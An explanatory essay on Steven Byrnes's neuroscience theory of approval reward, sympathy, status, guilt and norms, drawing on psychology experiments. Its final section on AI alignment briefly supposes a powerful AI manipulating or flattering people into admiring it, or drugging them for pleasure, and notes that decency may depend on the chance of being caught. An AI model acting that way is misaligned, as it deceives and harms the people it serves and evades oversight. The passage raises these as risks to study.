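| Signal for another person's apparent feeling | The hypothalamus or brainstem | Hypothetical, and it may not have its own group of neurons |
| Friend value | Two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, probably in the hypothalamus | Hypothetical, modelled on hunger and fullness |
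| Brief arousal | The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem | Its activity can rise and fall within half a second |

Byrnes regards the inborn detectors, the short-term predictors, and the division between learning and steering subsystems as "rock-solid", but the evidence for some of these is too mixed to warrant that much confidence. He feels "pretty good" about the parts of the proposal that cover the control of attention and the reading of other people's feelings. He considers the compassion/spite circuit itself much more speculative and, at best, oversimplified.

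To find the social attention reflex, he proposes starting from a detector that should trigger it. Researchers would identify the neurons that detect faces, trace where their fibres go, and study each target. A target that also responded to voices and touch would be a strong candidate, and a stronger one if switching it on briefly reduced the cortex's response to signals from the body.

The first step is hard because nobody has yet identified the inborn face detector. Tracing of this kind also requires animals, and mice recognise each other largely by smell, so the search might have to begin with smell rather than sight. Liu, Dulac and colleagues found preoptic neurons that respond when an isolated mouse meets another. These neurons are in the region Byrnes would search first, but they track the need for company over hours and days, while his proposed reflex would have to come and go within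 a second. Byrnes also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which he thinks researchers could produce within years. It would show every target of a detector at once, but experimenters would still have to record from those neurons in living mice to find out which respond to company.

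## Status and guilt as effects of wanting approval, 2023 to 2026

A girl finishes a piece on the piano, and her aunt smiles at her. The circuit that Byrnes proposed for sympathy would make the aunt's pleasure pleasant for the girl, but it would do the same if something else had pleased the aunt. Admiration is about a particular person, and on his account inborn circuits can detect that the aunt is pleased but not what pleased her. Byrnes thinks they don't need to, because the circuit is most active when the other person's feeling is likely to be about the observer.

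### From sympathy to approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he starts with eye contact:

1. One of the brainstem's inborn detectors responds to eyes looking straight at the observer. It triggers the social attention reflex strongly and raises arousal.
2. A person who makes eye contact is nearly always thinking, at that moment, about whoever she is looking at.
3. The girl's circuit therefore reads her aunt's feelings mostly when the aunt is thinking about her.
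4. Over the years, pleased faces reward the girl mostly when they are turned towards her, and she comes to want people to be pleased with her.

Someone turning to face her has the same effect, even if they are wearing sunglasses, and so does someone walking up and saying "hey". Byrnes thinks detectors like these are much older than status. A mouse hiding from a fox should run once the fox turns towards it, so animals have long benefited from detecting when another animal has noticed them.

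Some evidence supports the first step. In 2002 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns looked longer at a face whose eyes met theirs than at one looking away. In 2008 Jari Hietanen and colleagues found that people sweated more when a live person behind a glass panel looked straight at them than when she looked aside, but photographs had no such effect. In 2015 Hietanen and Aki Myllyneva found that the effect disappeared if people believed the person behind the glass couldn't see them.

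The eyes looked the same either way, so the belief must have changed the reaction. An inborn detector has no information about one-way glass. Byrnes's theory allows learned predictors to trigger the reflex, but to explain this result, they would also have to suppress it.

Timing doesn't fully solve a problem with Byrnes's 2019 account, which couldn't distinguish a classmate laughing at a girl from one laughing with her. Both are looking at her and enjoying it. If she already regards the mocking classmate as an enemy, his pleasure will hurt. But mockery often hurts most when it comes from someone she wants as a friend, and then the circuit should make it pleasant. Byrnes could say that mockery instantly turns a friend into an enemy, or that she has learned what usually follows it, but either answer needs something besides eye contact.

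Byrnes argues that people who crave admiration need not be especially sympathetic, even though one circuit produces both motives, because the result depends on what usually triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but does react to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He thinks many autistic people react strongly to people nearby but avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, so they learn sympathy more than the wish to be admired.

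A small study by Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011) fits this. People without autism gave more to charity when someone was watching, while autistic people gave about the same either way. Byrnes also predicts, but has not checked, that extraverts and thrill-seekers care more about status relative to sympathy.

### Whose admiration counts

Byrnes arrived at this account after several revisions. In December 2023 he proposed an inborn drive to be admired by people whom one admires, and he rewrote the proposal in June 2024 as *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. He uses "like or admire" to mean that the thought of someone has positive valence, as the thought of a singer does for a teenage fan. If the fan imagines that the singer thinks well of her, her brain makes that thought rewarding, and the more she admires the singer, the more rewarding it is.

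This version required an inborn circuit to recognise a thought about what someone else thinks of oneself. When a reader asked how the brain could do that, Byrnes suggested two thoughts in quick succession, one about the singer and one from her point of view. The circuit would tell them apart by where attention was directed in space. He has since abandoned that use of spatial attention. The eye-contact account avoids the problem because the circuit needs to recognise only a feeling.

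| Version | What is rewarding | Whose opinion counts most |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 and June 2024 | The thought that someone likes or admires one | People one likes or admires |
| November 2024 | Someone's apparent pleasure while they attend to one | People with whom an encounter seems important, unless they are enemies |
| November 2025, "approval reward" | The same, including pleasure at what one does or is associated with | The same, or in his shorthand "friends and idols" |

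The 2024 change replaced admiration with arousal. Byrnes noticed that people can long for a boss's approval while liking her only mildly. He also mentions his nine-year-old son, who constantly tried to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Some people raise arousal because others have an inborn reaction to a trait such as height, and some because they have power over one's life. This would explain why a mistake in front of a famous scientist is much more embarrassing than one in front of a stranger.

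In 2025 Byrnes stopped treating the wish to be admired as a drive of its own. He now thinks approval reward has three main effects, all produced directly:

- People seek credit and avoid blame.
- They want others to like and admire them.
- They follow the norms of people who matter to them. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds, for example, and ignore forty-year-olds.

Byrnes contrasts his theory with the view that people do everything for prestige. Suppose a man brings Zoe good news. On the prestige view, he enjoys it because she will think better of him later. Byrnes thinks the reward is her pleasure as he tells her. Byrnes admits the two theories predict much the same behaviour.

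By June 2026 he had added a warning to *Valence & Liking / Admiring* that little in it was still worth reading. One part he withdrew was its explanation of how tastes spread. He had thought that if a girl adores a skateboarder, her liking would spread to skateboarding by simple association, and she would take it up. He now thinks this effect would wear off, because her brain would learn that thinking of her idol on a skateboard leads to pleasure but thinking of herself on one doesn't. He thinks she skates because she imagines her idol seeing her.

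This helps explain why cattle can bring status in one society and citations in another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes adds a second way for something to become a source of pride. A man who simply loves wine finds other enthusiasts exciting and starts to admire them. Imagining their approval then makes him proud of being a connoisseur, even if none of his friends drink.

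### Inborn wish or learned strategy

Byrnes argues that the wish for admiration is inborn, not learned from the benefits admiration brings, because it appears early and reliably, varies in strength between people, and persists even when admiration brings no benefit. A commenter objected that he was counting both universality and variation as evidence for genes. An inborn drive can be both universal and variable, since everyone gets hungry and some people get hungrier than others, but so can a learned habit.

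A stronger reason to think the wish for approval is inborn is that people seem unable to switch it off. In 2003 Mark Leary and colleagues tested people who insisted that others' opinions didn't affect how they felt about themselves. Approval and rejection by strangers changed their self-esteem as much as other participants'. However, a habit learned over twenty years may also be impossible to switch off.

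In 2025, Byrnes also argued that if people keep doing something, either an inborn reward follows within about a second or they are consciously doing it for a further goal. Nobody thinks about career prospects every time a friend laughs at their joke, so he concludes that the laugh itself must be rewarding. The argument depends on his theory of how the brain learns. It also makes it harder to explain the children who came to enjoy plain broccoli, unless something about eating broccoli is rewarding in itself.

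### Did evolution give people a desire for status?

Writers on AI often use evolution as a warning about how hard it is to give a mind a chosen goal. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, sets out the usual argument. Natural selection made certain things feel good because they led to more descendants, but people pursue the good feelings and birth rates are falling. Eli Tyre replied in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) that selection had been remarkably successful at giving people a different goal, social status. People reliably learn what high status is, though its signs vary, and many pursue it with great ingenuity.

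Byrnes disagreed that selection had given people the concept of status. One person wants to be a film star, another a classical musician, and a third wants to sit at the popular table at school. An observer can call all three status-seeking, but none of them needs the idea of status. Tyre answered that he meant an intuitive concept, not a verbal one. Curiosity, he said, makes people do interesting things without their planning to maximise it, whereas some people do seem to plan their lives around status. Another participant suggested that status is useful for almost any goal, so people who want other things will learn to seek it.

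In July 2026 Byrnes argued that genes can build a reaction to other people's happiness because the thoughts "I am happy" and "you are happy" share a concept, and the body has an inborn signal for that concept. The reaction starts with people in the same room and later extends to similar situations, such as praise on an internet forum. In his view, genes have no such starting point for "having many descendants", or for status as such. He added that there may be no clear answer to whether approval reward produces a desire for exactly status, because people decide what counts as status partly by looking at what everyone pursues.

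If Byrnes is right, people should care less about rank than about the regard of those they meet. Consistent with this, Cameron Anderson and colleagues reported in 2012 that the respect and admiration people had in their face-to-face groups predicted their happiness better than their income and education did. But Tyre could reply that an intuitive concept of status might also be about the people nearby.

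### Prestige, dominance and self-esteem

Any account of status has to cover the different ways people get it. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished *prestige*, which others freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value, from *dominance*, which rests on force or threats. They argued that prestige evolved with human culture, because learners who defer to an expert get a chance to watch and copy. Observers can tell the two kinds of status apart because people gather round a prestigious person and watch her closely, but keep their distance from a dominant one and avoid his eyes.

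In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich review growing evidence that dominance matters in people and is separate from prestige. In 2013 Joey Cheng and colleagues put 191 people into small groups to decide which supplies they would need after a crash on the moon. Members whom others found intimidating (dominance) or respected (prestige) had more influence on the group's decisions, but only the respected members were better liked. *The psychological foundations and socioecological variability of human social status* adds a third source of status, the support of allies.

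Byrnes defines status as a shared, unspoken understanding of how much someone can get their own way without others objecting. In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), he says a dominant person leads because others are afraid to object, and a prestigious person leads because others want to follow. He doubts that people have an inborn drive to lead or to imitate successful people, because such drives would have to refer to learned concepts. He proposes two simpler drives, a wish to be admired and a wish to be feared.

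The "drive to feel feared" has a separate circuit, which would make it rewarding to notice that another person seems frightened or submissive, as a rat does when it rolls onto its back. Like approval reward, this drive would depend on the observer's arousal and be strongest during eye contact. Byrnes noticed that the circuit might wrongly reward someone who saw a friend give in to a bully threatening them both. He suggests it switches off when the observer is also afraid.

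Experiments on mice provide suggestive evidence. Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues reported in 2016 that some male mice learned to poke their noses into a hole to get access to a weaker male, which they then attacked. Suppressing activity in part of the hypothalamus reduced these attempts. The chance to attack was evidently rewarding, but the experiment can't show whether the other mouse's submission was also rewarding.

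Approval reward explains prestige well, including why people crowd round someone they admire. It explains less about why people look up to experts in the first place. Since 2024 it has also distinguished prestige from dominance less clearly, because it now implies that a frightening boss's smile is highly rewarding as long as the worker doesn't regard her as an enemy. Alliances presumably involve the friend value, but a person can back an ally for purely practical reasons.

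In 1995, Leary and his colleagues proposed that a person's self-esteem is a *sociometer*, a gauge of how likely others are to accept or reject them. In one of their experiments, people felt worse about themselves after being told that their group had voted to exclude them, but not after being told that they had been excluded at random. Byrnes made a similar claim in *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, that self-esteem matters to people only because of what others think, but he withdrew the section containing it in May 2026.

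Byrnes now explains self-esteem by pride, which in his view is approval reward from an imagined audience. Someone who puts on baggy jeans his friends would like can get a faint reward just from imagining his friends seeing him. Byrnes guesses that people do this perhaps ten thousand times a day, usually without noticing. When someone important compliments one of his essays, for example, he has an urge to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

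Thoughts about oneself would then usually include some idea of how one looks to others. A man whose friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms would consider his walks part of who he is and his reading a bad habit. If his friends had the opposite tastes, he would see the two the other way round. This is an appealing explanation of how social approval could shape what people want to want, but nobody has counted how often people have such thoughts or shown that they are rewarding.

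### Guilt and shame

Psychologists usually distinguish guilt from shame, though people often use the words interchangeably. Guilt is about something a person has done and makes them want to repair it, while shame is about being bad, or looking bad to others, and makes them want to hide.

In 2016, Daniel Sznycer and colleagues tested the link between shame and other people's opinions. They gave people in the United States, India and Israel a set of short scenarios, such as being caught stealing. Some people rated how much shame they would feel in each situation, and others rated how much less they would think of someone in it. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sadness and anxiety didn't track other people's opinions in this way.

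Shame doesn't require wrongdoing. In a 2018 study by Theresa Robertson, Sznycer and others, people could contribute money to a shared pot. The experimenters then told each player, at random, that the others did or did not want to continue with them. Exclusion made even the most generous players more ashamed, while contributing little did not. This is much what one would expect from approval reward, which responds to disapproval, deserved or not. Byrnes suggests that people look away when embarrassed because eye contact raises both people's arousal, which makes the disapproval hurt more.

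Guilt involves more than wanting approval. In 1994 Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued that it arises mainly between people who are close, typically when one has hurt or neglected the other. They traced it to sharing the other person's suffering and fearing the loss of the relationship. These two sources resemble Byrnes's sympathy reward and approval reward, although he derived his from a theory about brain circuits.

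The two parts may develop at different ages. In 2016 Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello arranged for a toy structure to fall apart in front of two- and three-year-olds. They varied whether the child or an adult caused the collapse, and whether the damage upset anyone. The two-year-olds helped to repair the toy when somebody was upset, whoever had caused the collapse. The three-year-olds helped most when they had caused the damage themselves and it had upset someone.

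### A guilty thought that nobody will discover

Byrnes discusses blame, pride and shame but doesn't give a separate circuit for guilt. His two rewards can nevertheless be combined to explain the boy who broke his sister's model aeroplane. The second and third steps apply his general theory to a case he doesn't work through:

1. When the boy has broken things before, his sister has glared at him. Her displeasure was unpleasant through approval reward.
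2. When the cat broke something, she was upset but didn't glare at him. His predictors therefore linked the penalty to the cortical pattern for "I did it", in the way the girl's predictor linked fear to spiders and not to the bathroom.
3. This time he glues the wing back on and his sister never notices. His thought that he broke it still activates the pattern, so the prediction makes him feel bad.
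4. If he also imagines how she would feel if she knew, sympathy reward adds to the discomfort.

This fills the gap in Byrnes's 2019 account, which implied that the boy would feel the same about the cat's accidents as about his own. Genes don't have to specify the thought "I did it", because a predictor can learn to recognize it.

The third step relies on the way a feeling can persist when a person knows there is no danger, like the fear of a spider they know is harmless. Byrnes thinks a secret misdeed can feel wrong in the same way, because it resembles earlier ones that people found out about. He thinks this effect may be small.

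In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants, in which people could secretly lie for money, for example about a die roll. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want to be honest as well as to look honest.

Byrnes describes something like this in himself. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. He would mind being caught even if the other person didn't care about the lie, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he is protecting his pride in being honest more than avoiding anyone's anger.

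His learning rule also implies that guilt should fade if a person keeps getting away with something. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues gave people repeated chances to mislead a partner for their own benefit. The participants' lies grew larger, and their amygdalas responded less and less. This fits the prediction, but it is only one laboratory task, and some people feel guilty about a secret for decades.

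The account is weakest at explaining what guilt makes people do. Approval reward could lead the boy to apologise or to hide the glue. Sympathy gives him a reason to repair the aeroplane, but if his sister is happy with it, a confession would only upset her and make her angry with him. People sometimes confess anyway, perhaps because they have learned that confession usually brings forgiveness or because they take pride in owning up, but neither explanation follows from the two rewards.

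Blame explains Byrnes's own guilt better than sympathy does. He writes that when he carries something fragile with a colleague, he prefers the colleague to take charge, even if the colleague knows slightly less about it. If they dropped it, he would then feel much less guilty, although the damage would be the same.

### Are norms learned or inborn?

Some psychologists think people have a more specialised inborn ability to learn and follow norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that one mechanism picks out the norms of a child's community and another makes people follow them and punish those who don't. Henrich and Maciej Chudek have defended a similar "norm psychology". Young children are quick to see rules. In 2016 Marco Schmidt and colleagues let three-year-olds watch an adult do something pointless with an unfamiliar object, just once and with no sign that this was the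 correct way to use it. When a puppet then did something else, many children protested.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), Cecilia Heyes argues that this ability is learned. She thinks people follow and enforce norms partly through general processes shared with other animals, such as learning from reward, and partly through explicit reasoning about what is right, a skill children construct from conversation and correction. By age three, a child has heard "not like that" thousands of times, so when the child protests at a puppet, this may reflect what the child has learned about adults.

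Byrnes's position lies between these. He proposes a specialised inborn reward but no inborn machinery for norms. If the cortex learns from scratch, the puzzle of the two cookies would apply to an inborn norm detector, because "the way we do things here" is a learned concept. Heyes avoids this puzzle, but her learners still need something to find rewarding, and approval reward could supply it. The two accounts would predict different behaviour in children whom nobody had praised, scolded or instructed about norms, but it would be unethical to raise children this way for an experiment.

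The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a different objection. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses learned categories such as "guilt" to interpret bodily sensations, which are mostly just pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. She argues that no inborn circuit is dedicated to guilt. In 2018 Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues analysed 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar reactions, and found no consistent pattern that distinguished one emotion from another.

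Byrnes partly agrees with Barrett. He warns in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that no everyday word for an emotion corresponds exactly to a brainstem signal. The explanation of the boy's guilt doesn't require a guilt signal either, only displeasure from two sources, which the boy learns to call by one name. Byrnes and Barrett disagree more about what underlies the emotion categories. Byrnes's theory requires inborn circuits that react specifically to other people, and measurements of sweating and heart rate are too crude to show whether such circuits exist.

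### Who starts the punishing

Approval reward more easily explains why people follow a norm than why they punish others for breaking it. Byrnes suggested that a person who criticises liars shows her friends that she values honesty, and so wins their approval. A reader pointed out that this works only if people already punish what they dislike. Otherwise, scolding a liar would reveal nothing about one's values, and nobody would start. Sympathy for victims might have led people to start punishing harmful acts, but it would not explain why they also mock strangers for their clothes.

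Byrnes replied with a two-step model. In his example of the first step, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth pushes for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Beth shifts from friend towards enemy in Alice's brain, and Alice gets angry with her. This step doesn't involve norms. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how the shift happens.

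In the second step, everybody learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they oppose. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty, and Ella has told a lie. If Carol gets angry at Ella, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol finds this prospect rewarding and may even work herself up into real anger.

The second step has experimental support. In 2016 Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people trusted someone more after seeing them pay to punish a selfish player, and that those who had punished did act in a more trustworthy way. People also punished less if they could show their good character by helping instead.

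The evidence from children is mixed. Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues found in 2015 that six-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, gave up sweets to punish unfairness towards other children, which suggests that this kind of punishment takes years to learn. But in 2022 Yasuhiro Kanakogi and colleagues reported that eight-month-olds punished an aggressor on a screen. The babies could make a stone fall on either of two figures by looking at that figure. After they watched one figure hurt the other, they looked at the aggressor more. Babies that young are very unlikely to be seeking approval, so if the finding holds up, punishment may have another source, such as anger on behalf of the victim.

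### People who feel little guilt

People who rarely feel guilty are a possible test of the idea that guilt comes from wanting approval. The psychologist Martha Stout wrote that the best sign of a sociopath, someone with little conscience, is an appeal for pity. Byrnes's explanation is that most people dislike being pitied because it isn't admiration, but someone with little approval reward doesn't mind and can use pity to get favours. He thinks the root cause is low arousal, which would weaken both sympathy and approval reward without affecting hunger and other drives.

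An experiment by James Blair and colleagues (1997) supports only part of this. They showed pictures to 18 prisoners with psychopathic traits and 18 other prisoners. The first group sweated less than the second at pictures of people in distress, but reacted normally to threatening pictures such as a pointed gun. A general lack of arousal should have reduced both reactions. Byrnes would have to say that only arousal caused by other people's feelings is low. Low arousal should also weaken the drive to feel feared, yet some people with psychopathic traits are intimidating bullies, perhaps because they find that threats work.

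A reader described the opposite combination to Byrnes. She said she felt almost no guilt or concern for others but was extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. If guilt came mainly from approval reward, she should have felt a lot of it. Byrnes suggested that she might have guilt without noticing it, because she had trouble identifying her own emotions. She agreed in part. After one of the worst things she had done, she had felt an unpleasant pressure in her head, which she later took to be a kind of guilt. But she had been intensely emotional as a child, and she thought she had also gradually suppressed guilt and empathy because they were so exhausting and miserable to feel.

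One person's self-description isn't enough to choose between theories, and Byrnes stressed that he was speculating. Researchers could test the combined account by measuring sympathy, sensitivity to approval and guilt separately in a large group, using bodily reactions and behaviour as well as questionnaires. If the account is right, guilt about harming someone should be weak when either sympathy or sensitivity to approval is low, and shame should depend mainly on sensitivity to approval.

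### A possible use in AI

Byrnes studies these motives because he hopes to build something similar into future AI that learns from rewards as a brain does. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that sympathy reward alone could lead a powerful AI to put everyone on a heroin drip, because that would give them so much pleasure. Approval reward might add pride in being honest and respecting what people want. But Byrnes worries that human decency depends on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful machine might not face. An AI that wanted approval might also flatter people or manipulate them into admiring it. He therefore prefers pride that grows out of another inborn motive, such as delight in understanding things. He doesn't know how to balance these motives, how to make the AI care about the right beings, or whether its inborn reactions should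 keep changing as it learns. His favourite plan is an AI that seeks the truth and tells people what it finds. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.
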